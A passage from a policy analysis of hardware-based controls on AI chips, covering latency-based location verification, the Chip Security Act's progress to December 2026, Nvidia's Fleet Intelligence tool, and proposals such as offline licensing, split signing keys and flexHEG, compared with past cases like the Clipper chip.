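where v is the speed of the signal and t is the round-trip time. The formula divides by two because the signal covers the distance twice. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in empty space, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows up to 100 km of distance.

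Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a GPU to a data centre in Singapore.

1. A trusted server in Singapore sends the GPU a random number and receives the signed reply 4 milliseconds later.
2. Over fibre, the GPU can be at most 400 km away. An inspector who doesn't want to assume that the signal went by fibre can use the full speed of light, which gives 600 km.
3. The south coast of China is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds over fibre, and more than 13 even at the full speed of light. The GPU is therefore not in China.
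4. A circle of 400 km around Singapore also includes much of Malaysia and part of Indonesia. A second server in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, gives a second circle, and the GPU must be where the two overlap.

The true distance is usually much shorter than the maximum because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. These factors can only delay the reply, so the inspector can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest result. For the same reason, an owner can make a chip seem farther from the server than it is, but not closer, as long as the key stays inside the chip.

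Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of this method at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Supporters of the bill use a more cautious figure of about 50 miles, as in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. Over fibre, 20 miles corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of unexplained round-trip delay, and 50 miles to about 0.8 milliseconds. This accuracy requires trusted servers fairly close to every approved data centre. Either figure is good enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, and the country matters most for an export control.

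### What a location check misses

The check can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. If a licensed company in Kuala Lumpur sold its chips to an unlicensed one across the city, the chips' location would still look correct. The check also doesn't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing time on a GPU in Malaysia over the internet without moving it.

The US government has tried to deal with remote rental separately. In November 2026 the export bureau BIS issued rules to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Companies need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A location check could help enforce such a licence by showing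 that the chips are still in the country, but someone has to examine the data centre's customers to find out who is using them.

A slow or missing reply is also hard to interpret. The chip may be in another country, on a congested network, under repair or switched off. It may also be in an "air-gapped" data centre, which its operator deliberately keeps off the internet. A missing reply is therefore a reason to ask the owner questions, and a regulator would need staff to follow up.

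Finally, a fast reply doesn't prove where a particular chip is if someone has extracted its private key, as researchers did with attestation keys from Intel SGX. Voltgrid News also relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could fake a chip's location. The method is most reliable against ordinary resellers, who can't take a processor apart, though they may be able to hide a shipment.

### How many chips go missing

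In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" that smugglers were taking the company's AI chips to China, as The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reported. By December 2026 he had told the Senate he believed smugglers were doing so, and the remaining dispute is about how much smuggling there is and what to do about it.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion were smuggled to China in 2024. That is $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, a plausible price for a data-centre GPU. The 140,000 figure matches the middle estimate in a 2025 CNAS report, which gave a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. A range that wide means researchers had little direct evidence of the total.

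The estimates of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined would imply that smuggling more than doubled in a year, but they are poor evidence of growth because they may rest on different methods. A working location check would improve these estimates even if it prevented no smuggling, because somebody could count for the first time how many exported chips had gone missing.

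### The Chip Security Act, May 2025 to December 2026

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in spring 2025 that the technology to track AI chips was readily available. He said much of it was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. On 15 May, he and seven other House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill would have required chipmakers to add location-verification technology to their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

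*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the draft covered data-centre chips and excluded consumer hardware. The draft left more intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down or collecting detailed data about its operation, for a later feasibility study. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version at length and compares its deadlines with the original's.

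The 2025 bill mandated a technical control, but the committee's 2026 version allows a wider choice of methods. It requires a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or physical. Accepted methods include timed signals, periodic on-site audits, and a company's certification that it keeps secure control of the chips. The Commerce Department would decide which methods apply, so it could satisfy the Act with auditors and inventories alone, without any control inside the chip.

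The wider choice accommodates air-gapped data centres, which can't answer signals from outside. But Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects that if owners know when a "periodic" audit is due, they may bring missing chips back for the day. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving unannounced or at very short notice. The committee's text does not require auditors to do the same.

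The deadlines also became longer.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a basic security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Commerce completes its study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
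| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, within 2 years of the study |

If the March version became law in December 2026, basic checks might not start until December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. These are the latest dates, so Commerce could act sooner. Rehman assumes that industry pressure produced the delays, which is plausible but unproven. The first rule can require only techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law, so manufacturers would not have to invent something within a year. The requirement mostly would not cover chips already abroad, because it applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country.

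The reporting rule partly addresses slow and missing replies. Whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of prohibited destinations, companies would have to inform BIS after a reasonable time to check or repair it. They would also have to report evidence of tampering.

Lawmakers addressed fears of a kill switch early on. According to CSIS, the 2025 draft prohibited features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. The Action Fund quotes a clause from a version later that year, under which nobody may read the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) The Action Fund overstates the clause when it concludes that the bill "explicitly forbids" these features. The clause would prevent Commerce from using this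 Act to demand a kill switch, but it wouldn't stop Nvidia from adding one or Congress from requiring one in another law. Foster already plans a separate bill under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach the Act and two other measures on China to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Beijing objected that American chip restrictions threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Support grew in the autumn as scrutiny of Nvidia's export compliance increased. On 12 November the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said consensus was growing for limits on chip exports to China (Reuters, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*).

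Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill, and his was the last approval needed, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026).

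On 4 December the Act was still not law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that negotiators expected to release the defence package within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the President sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances were good, but negotiators could still change its deadlines or methods. Faisal describes the Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that negotiators had kept the choice of methods. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures, described a stricter requirement, telling the hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

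Another bill in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation. The ban would last at least 18 months. If it passes, more Chinese buyers may turn to smugglers, and location checks would become more important.

### Whether it would be another Clipper chip

Nvidia's August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues against built-in controls, which it calls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Its main historical example is the Clipper chip. It also points to Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in other makers' processors that governments and companies rushed to fix, and argues that nobody should now create a vulnerability on purpose.

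Nvidia draws three lessons from Clipper. The first is that researchers found fundamental flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with the system. This is misleading, because the famous 1994 flaw let users avoid government access and did not expose their calls to anyone. The flaw is better evidence that a determined owner may be able to get around a control. That is also a serious problem for location checks, but it is not the one Nvidia described.

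Nvidia's second point is that Clipper created a central weakness for adversaries to exploit. The escrowed keys were a tempting target, though no theft of one is known. Location checks also depend on a central secret, the key Nvidia uses to sign its chips' certificates, but Nvidia already needs that key for the attestation it sells to customers. A thief could use it to make false reports look genuine, which would damage enforcement, but could not use it to read a customer's data. Nvidia's objection is much stronger against kill switches, since someone who stole the power to disable GPUs could shut down hospitals and data centres.

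Nvidia's last point is that buyers distrusted the product simply because it gave the government access. The history supports this, although Clipper's price and cheaper alternatives also put buyers off.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that location checks differ from Clipper in three ways, one of which is that they need no new hardware. This is true for chips that already have an attestation key, and the Action Fund says working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100. A software update is cheaper than Clipper's special chip and can reach some chips already installed. However, the March text also allows hardware mechanisms, and Commerce could require stronger ones later.

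The Action Fund's second difference is the most important. Clipper existed so that police could listen to calls, while a location check does not involve the content of anyone's computing. A timed reply contains a random number and a signature, neither of which reveals what model a customer is training. The power and temperature readings that operators already collect are more revealing, since Rahman and Tajdari could recognise AI training from them. The Action Fund argues that a rough location is much less sensitive than these readings, which is fair if regulators receive only the location.

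The Action Fund also contrasts Clipper, as a classified government programme, with a transparent process that companies control. Clipper's cipher was secret, but the chip itself and its standard were public, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. The Action Fund adds that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion. However, according to Rehman, one section of the committee's text allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every advanced chip exported. A buyer in Kuala Lumpur may also see little difference between a US agency and a US company that must report to it.

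The Action Fund's reassurance that the software would be "transparent and controlled by the chip's owner" is part of what distinguishes it from a back door, but it also means that a smuggler who owns the chip can switch the software off. The check would then work mainly by identifying chips that had stopped reporting, and the regulator would still depend on investigators, though with better leads.

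Clipper is therefore a good warning about kill switches but a fairly poor one about location checks. The two sides were also partly arguing about different things. Nvidia's post does not mention location verification. It defends optional software that the user controls, and the Action Fund quotes that defence in support of the bill.

### The industry's objections and Nvidia's change of course

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Other trade groups warned that the bill would make American companies less competitive and that air-gapped data centres could not comply, though the alternatives in the bill largely address the second objection.

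In a joint letter, trade associations also wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before any requirement took effect. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because the same groups opposed the deployment that would provide the test. The industry's concern is still reasonable, because a method that works on a few prototypes may produce too many false alarms across millions of chips. A gradual rollout would address that risk better than waiting for proof.

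Nvidia's engineers appear to have been less doubtful than its trade association. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster told MIT Technology Review on 12 November that Nvidia representatives had privately assured him the company could implement the measures. He remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". His account is not conclusive, because they put nothing in writing, Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, and Foster is a sponsor of the bill. But it agrees with other evidence. The Action Fund had already quoted Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia had built something close to it.

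That product is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia introduced in December 2025 for customers who wanted to monitor their own GPUs. It is free and open source, so customers can inspect it. It tracks the health of GPUs, verifies them by attestation, and estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

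Nvidia announced on 30 November that GPU rental companies outside the United States (neoclouds) will have to use the tool. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS will be able to audit customers' records of where their chips are. It also cites Bloomberg's view that the announcement was a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery and to apply the new remote-access rules worldwide. It also created a chief compliance officer position that will report to Huang and the board.

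The announcement applies the requirement to non-US neoclouds, but not to American cloud companies or to foreign companies that buy GPUs for their own use. About 100,000 GPUs are monitored, but nobody outside Nvidia can calculate what share of its data-centre GPUs that is, because the company hasn't published the total number in use.

According to Nvidia, as reported by Voltgrid News, the tool's attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It doesn't cover the H100 and H200, which are still valuable to smugglers. The limit is probably in Nvidia's software support rather than the chip, since each H100 has its own signing key and prototypes have run on it. Nvidia could presumably add support with an update.

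Voltgrid News lists several other things Nvidia has not disclosed:

- the date on which the requirement starts
- the chip models it covers
- the consequences for a company that refuses
- whether BIS will receive data outside its audits

Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips to a company that rejects its location tool or stops reporting, but it has not said that it will. Its control over future sales is its main source of influence over chips it has already delivered.

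Nvidia described the new measures as part of its commitment to national security, though the timing suggests other motives as well. It announced them three days before Huang's Senate hearing, when Congress was close to passing a requirement anyway. Nvidia therefore had good reason to show that its own tool was adequate before Commerce chose a different one. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had developed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, although the company had first offered it as a way to manage GPUs. He also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. A location tool would test that belief, because Nvidia would have less excuse for not knowing about diversion.

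Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for GPUs. He complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another compliance requirement, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". His answer supports the argument that buyers will tolerate a location check in return for access to chips, but he is only one seller, and his willingness depended on approvals that the US government had not promised.

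### China's inquiry into the H20

China reacted to the proposals before Congress had voted on any of them. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20 and submit documents. Nvidia had designed this chip for China, with lower performance to comply with US export limits, and the US government had just agreed to let it resume sales. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and American experts' statements that the technology for locating and remotely disabling Nvidia's chips was mature.

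Nvidia denied that the chips had back doors and published its post on Clipper less than a week later, so the post was aimed at Chinese customers as well as American lawmakers. Nobody has published evidence of a back door in the H20. The Chip Security Act was meant mainly for chips that are not supposed to be in China, so a Chinese company with a legally purchased H20 would have had little to fear from an accurate location report. It had more reason to worry that later updates could add functions beyond reporting location.

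Sales of the H20 never recovered. In August 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work, and Nvidia told some suppliers to stop production. Nvidia's H20 revenue was about $50 million in the quarter that ended that October. Its finance chief said large orders had not arrived because of geopolitics and growing competition in China.

The inquiry probably contributed to this, but its effect is hard to separate from that of China's wish to build up its own chipmakers. Chinese officials had also reportedly taken offence when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that America wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to its technology. China might have discouraged purchases for these reasons even if nobody in Congress had proposed tracking, but the proposal gave it a security argument for doing so, much as trusted computing had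 given it one for developing its alternative to the TPM.

In late 2026 the US government allowed some sales of the more powerful H200 to China, but Nvidia had stopped selling it there. Faisal reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, although it had told investors to expect no revenue from the country. So Chinese buyers were still buying large numbers of Nvidia products more than a year after the summons.

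## Proposals for AI chips that need a licence to run or report their use

A location check can show a regulator that a chip has left Singapore, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. Several researchers, and one of the congressmen behind the Chip Security Act, want controls that do more. Some of these controls would stop a chip from running without a current signed permission. Others would make the chip report how much computing it has done, or limit how many chips can work together. The most ambitious would put a supervising processor beside each AI chip and seal both in a tamper-resistant case. In early December 2026, all of these were still proposals.

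### How an operating licence would work

Two reports from January 2024 proposed "offline licensing", under which a chip does a set amount of work and then needs new permission to continue. One was by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that often works for the US government. They were looking for features that could exempt chips from export controls. The other was *Secure, Governable Chips*, by CNAS. Both surveyed a broad range of possible mechanisms. Three months later, Petrie (2024) worked out a simple version that needs only new firmware in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*.

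In this design, a licence is a small signed file that specifies one chip, an amount of use and a licence number. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second, so this licence would last it about a week.

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number, along with anything else the regulator wants to know, such as its location and purpose.
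2. The regulator signs a licence with its private key and sends it back.
3. The chip checks the signature, checks that the licence names this chip, and checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
4. It permanently records the number and adds the allowance to an internal meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops until it finds another licence.

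The owner can receive the licence by email and carry it to the chip, so the scheme also works in data centres that aren't connected to the internet. The regulator doesn't have to find a smuggled chip or send it a signal, because the chip stops working when it no longer gets new licences. This would give export officials control similar to what game publishers have over players. The chip also doesn't have to detect what kind of computation it is running, so Petrie expected the change to be simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter.

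The firmware version has two main weaknesses. The first is that owners of existing chips would have to install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases, but buyers of smuggled chips would have neither, so the update would mostly reach honest owners. The second is that the chip remains open to physical attack, although Petrie thinks such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which presents licences as a "pause button" for AI development, likewise warns that well-resourced actors may be able to tamper with firmware.

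Petrie wants a regulator to decide who gets a licence, because a chipmaker might be reluctant to refuse its own customers. But the regulator's public key is stored in the chip's firmware, which the chipmaker signs. Nvidia could therefore replace the regulator's key, and so could anyone who stole Nvidia's signing key.

### Representative Foster's bill

Representative Bill Foster wants to make licences compulsory. In early May 2025 he was planning a single bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Blocking startup was more complex to build than tracking, and the Act he introduced ten days later called only for a study of it. He now plans a separate bill for 2027 that would require an advanced GPU to have a valid licence before it could connect, Newsroom America reported.

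Soon after introducing the Act, Foster gave more detail in a talk titled *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. Owners would renew their licences about every six months. Each time a GPU started, it would compare the licence's expiry date with a trusted timer, which Foster said Nvidia's modules already contain. The scheme also needs a startup check that nobody can bypass, and he could not confirm from Nvidia's public documents that current chips guarantee one.

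Foster wants his scheme to do more than prevent smuggling. He said that if a company stopped reporting what it did with its chips, the government could raise the matter at the next renewal, and he gave a company owned by Elon Musk as an example. He also hopes that international AI safety conferences will one day negotiate the conditions for a licence. His scheme could therefore become a general system for regulating AI, both at home and abroad.

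### Dividing the key among several countries

A licensing authority could halt every chip that depends on its licences, and Foster doubts that the world would give that power to the US government. He told his audience that scientists he knew in Europe and Asia now deeply distrusted it. He proposes dividing the signing key among six countries that control essential steps in chipmaking, so that any four together can issue a licence.

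Cryptographers have known since the 1970s how to require four countries to act together. One method sets the key as the height at which a cubic curve crosses the vertical axis and gives each country a different point elsewhere on the curve. Four points determine the curve, so any four countries can calculate the key, while three learn nothing about it. Alternatively, each country can keep its own complete key, and the chip can require signatures from four of them.

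Clipper also had a divided key, but agents needed both halves. Requiring four of six allows for the loss of two holders, which matters to Foster because he worries that Taiwan's government might not survive a war. The arrangement has a less obvious consequence, however. If a licence needs k signatures from n countries, then

countries needed to issue a licence = k
countries needed to block every licence = n − k + 1

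If a licence needs signatures from four of six countries, any three can stop all the chips by refusing to sign. If it needed only two signatures, five countries would have to refuse, but any two could license whomever they liked. No threshold fully prevents both abuses, and the power to refuse is more dangerous when chips stop by default.

The countries Foster has in mind are all American partners, so sharing the key with them might reassure a buyer in Germany but would do little to reassure one in China. Firmware updates would also need several signatures, because dividing the licensing key achieves little if one company can still change the firmware alone.

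### Thousands of checks on one chip

A licence check in firmware can fail at a single point. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building the check into the circuitry thousands of times. Each "security block" would control a simple but essential step, such as routing data left or right, and would perform it only with a recent licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret project trying to unlock 10,000 chips or more on a budget of about $1 billion, and treats hostile states as a harder case.

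Each block needs about 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so the cost in chip area for 10,000 blocks is

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

Each block needs only the regulator's public key, which the manufacturer wires into the circuit, so the chip stores no secret that a laboratory could extract. But nobody can change the wiring after the sale, so if the authorities lost the private key, every chip would stop for good when its allowance ran out. Anyone who stole the key could license any chip. Intel faced a similar problem with the HDCP master key. Petrie suggests backups in several places, joint control by several parties, and different keys for different batches of chips, which would at least limit the damage.

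One calculation in the paper assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, or two billion licences a day. Computers can sign that many, but governments could not review each one, so joint control would in practice mean several national servers that approve requests automatically until an official intervenes.

The paper describes a design for future chips and reports no tests on a manufactured one. Its basic argument is still a good reply to critics such as the blogger struct (2024), who called the RAND and CNAS proposals conceptually very similar to DRM. Many DRM systems failed everywhere once somebody found one weakness. Thousands of identical blocks could also share a design flaw, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography.

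### Counting computation

A meter could also be used only for reporting. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that would produce verifiable reports on the amount of computing, the data and the training methods behind a model. The amount of computing is the easiest of these to define. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would take almost four months to reach that threshold.

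Training runs use many chips, so measuring a run's total computation requires adding up the chips' separate counts without counting any work twice. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes signed "receipts" that accompany the data. If three chips contribute 3, 4 and 5 units of work to a result, a further receipt can state that the result took 12 units, or only that it took fewer than 20. The developer then passes on only the final receipt and keeps the details private.

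Receipts can also help show that something did not happen. Suppose a data centre could have performed C operations in a month and its receipts, including those for idle time, account for R. Then

largest possible hidden run = C − R

The 10,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations a month. If receipts covered 90% of that capacity, a hidden run could have used at most about a fortieth of the 10²⁶-operation threshold that month.

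A developer might still get around the method by bringing in the results of earlier, uncounted computation disguised as ordinary training data. Petrie and colleagues consider this problem open but probably solvable. They are less hopeful about detecting misuse, because a program that searches software for vulnerabilities does the same computation whether its user wants to repair or exploit them.

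### Limiting how many chips work together

The fixed groups and adjustable caps described by O'Gara and colleagues both depend on controlling fast connections between chips. One way to do this is to encrypt the connections, so that a chip can exchange data only with approved chips. The same encryption would protect a developer's model from theft, which gives chip owners a reason to want it.

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal, combines fixed groups and slow outside connections with metering and licences. Its incentive is harsher than CNAS's offer to exempt approved chips from new restrictions. Existing export controls would stay, and the government would extend them to more sales of chips that lacked the security features.

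### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

Each control described so far enforces one kind of rule. Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or flexHEG, would provide a general platform for all of them. The idea came from David "davidad" Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account, and ARIA commissioned the fuller three-part study that followed in April 2025.

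The design has two main parts. A "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read everything that goes in or out. A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips and their memory. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The trigger for this is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

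The owner can use the guarantee processor to prove things to others, such as how much computation a model took. The processor can also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run above a certain size that lacks an approved safety test. The power to set those rules could belong to the owner, a government or a group of states that must agree on each change. To keep the rules and security fixes current, the device could block the AI chip unless the owner installs an update about every three months.

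Everyone affected, including rival governments, would need to trust the hardware. The study therefore proposes making the design open source and having outside experts take apart a sample of finished devices to check that they match it. That is much more openness than Clipper's designers allowed, and more than Nvidia offers for its GPUs.

Dalrymple originally imagined a device that would never report to anyone. It would enforce agreed rules by itself, and some of those rules would limit all later ones, so no government could add surveillance afterwards. The 2025 study, which he co-wrote, concludes that this is probably infeasible, at least at first. Nobody can yet define "backdoor" or "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to reject an update that contains one. Early devices would also need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a register of each chip's owner and location.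 The design would give the Chinese regulator that questioned Nvidia about the H20 no technical guarantee against new functions later, only the promise that several parties would have to approve them.

### What Nvidia's chips already offer

The closest product on sale is Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs, which extends the idea of an enclave from the main processor to the GPU. It encrypts a customer's data and models while the GPU works on them, and lets the customer check the system by attestation. Cloud customers want it for the reasons they wanted Intel SGX. Petrie and colleagues think this attestation could also help show that a group of chips is still where it should be and doing what its owner declared.

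They also note that in April 2025 Nvidia's confidential computing did not yet cover work spread over several GPUs, which includes any large training run, though the company had suggested that its next generation would. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second part of the study, add that confidential computing stops other devices from reading the GPU's memory directly, which protects the customer but would also shut out a separate guarantee processor. Meanwhile, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were building software that uses enclaves to keep a credible record of how a developer trained a model.

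### Time and cost

The estimates vary mainly with how much of the hardware has to change.

| Design | Date of estimate | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Licences in firmware | 2024 | Trial version in 3 months, sturdier one in 6, in use within 12 |
| Licences in dedicated hardware | 2024 | 2 to 4 years |
| FlexHEG parts added to existing machines | 2025 | Faster than built-in hardware; the goal was large-scale use by 2027 |
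| FlexHEG built into new chips | 2025 | 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips in leading AI development |
| Thousands of security blocks | 2025 | A future chip generation, with no date |

Under Petrie's first estimate, firmware licences could have been in use by spring 2025, but in November 2026 Foster was still preparing the bill that would require them. Petrie had estimated the engineering time, while the delay has been mostly political.

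The 3.7 to 7.9 years consist of one to four years to change the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones. If Nvidia started in January 2027, the process would finish between about September 2030 and late 2034. Older chips would remain useful for smaller jobs after that.

Adding parts to existing servers would be quicker. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card with one that also serves as the guarantee processor, which other companies might be able to make without much help from Nvidia. CNAS also proposed working in stages. The first chips would only have to make tampering visible to an inspector, and later generations would resist tampering well enough to need fewer inspections.

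Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that buyers would accept an added cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation demands it and 20% with strong political support. For a $1 billion data centre, that is $10–20 million, $50 million and $200 million respectively. These figures are targets for designers, not estimates of what a state-resistant enclosure would cost.

Petrie wrote or co-wrote most of these estimates, and he and Kulp are also among O'Gara's co-authors. The general agreement that such controls are feasible therefore comes from a small group of people. Petrie and colleagues also expected the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule of January 2025, to create some of the demand for secure hardware, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

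### Objections and replies

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse". They answer that rules could require the consent of several major states, which would make it hard for any one of them to pursue its own political aims, and that devices used only for verification would give governments no new power to coerce anyone. The second reply is stronger, but relying on it means giving up enforcement. It also doesn't help with licences, because their purpose is to let an authority stop a chip. Nvidia's complaint about kill switches applies directly to licences.

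A licensing system can also block legitimate users if the authority's servers fail or a cable breaks. Petrie's 2025 paper proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. Longer licences make these interruptions less likely but let smugglers use chips for longer before the licences expire. A chip stolen at a random moment has, on average, half its licence left, which is three or four days for a weekly licence and three months for Foster's six-month licence.

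FlexHEG suggests a less disruptive response to an expired licence, in which the device could fall back to a basic set of rules that still allowed small groups of chips to work. Streaming services do something similar when they send a lower-quality picture to devices they don't trust. A hospital could then keep running its models during a licence dispute, while a company training a leading model would have to stop.

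Buyers might also go elsewhere. CSIS asks whether the world would still trust American technology with such controls inside. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push demand towards smugglers and suppliers outside Western rules. He still favours controls like flexHEG if an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees them, but warns that older hardware and civil liberties would complicate their adoption.

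Petrie replied in 2024 that controls could let chipmakers sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. Those customers could not buy any other American chip, so some would probably accept a licensed one. The offer would appeal less to buyers who can already get unrestricted chips, and least in China, where officials were already suspicious of the H20. Foster relies on the United States and its partners controlling the essential steps in making advanced chips. Petrie and colleagues are more cautious, and concede that any state able to make its own chips could gradually leave the system by producing chips without the controls.

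## What the cases share and where they differ

Eight kinds of hardware with a built-in control, from the Clipper chip to Nvidia's gaming cards, reached buyers. The first table compares how the controls worked and who backed them, and the second compares what happened to them. The tables omit the broadcast flag and the Hollings bill because neither took effect.

| Case | Kind of control | Kind of mandate | Key holder | Benefit to the owner | Substitutes |
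|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Third-party access | Government purchasing | Two federal agencies | Stronger encryption than DES | Many other encryption products |
| TPM | Reporting | Dominant platform | Maker certifies; owner controls most keys | Disk encryption | Older Windows, Linux |
| Digital audio recorders | Restricting | Law | None | Protection from copyright suits | CDs, cassettes, later computers |
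| Video cassette recorders | Restricting | Law | None | None | DVDs, digital recorders |
| DVD, Blu-ray and HDCP | Restricting | Technology licence | The licensors | Access to the studios' films | Few |
| Game consoles | Restricting | The platform's owner | Console maker | Low price for the performance | PCs |
| Intel SGX | Reporting, with an enclave | Intel's decision; disc licence for 4K films on PCs | Intel | 4K discs on PCs; customers' trust on servers | Disc players; AMD's enclaves |
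| Nvidia mining limiter | Restricting | Nvidia's decision | Nvidia | None directly | Unrestricted cards |

| Case | Time to first public failure | Means of repair | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | 14 months after the announcement | None; NIST accepted the risk | Commercial failure by 1996 |
| TPM | About 8 years | Firmware updates and new keys | In nearly every new PC |
| Digital audio recorders | No reliable date; computers avoided the control from 1998 | None | Law in force, hardly any market |
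| Video cassette recorders | No reliable date | None | Law in force, hardly any new machines |
| DVD, Blu-ray and HDCP | Under 1 year to almost 3 years | None for DVD; revocation for Blu-ray; a new version of HDCP | Still in use |
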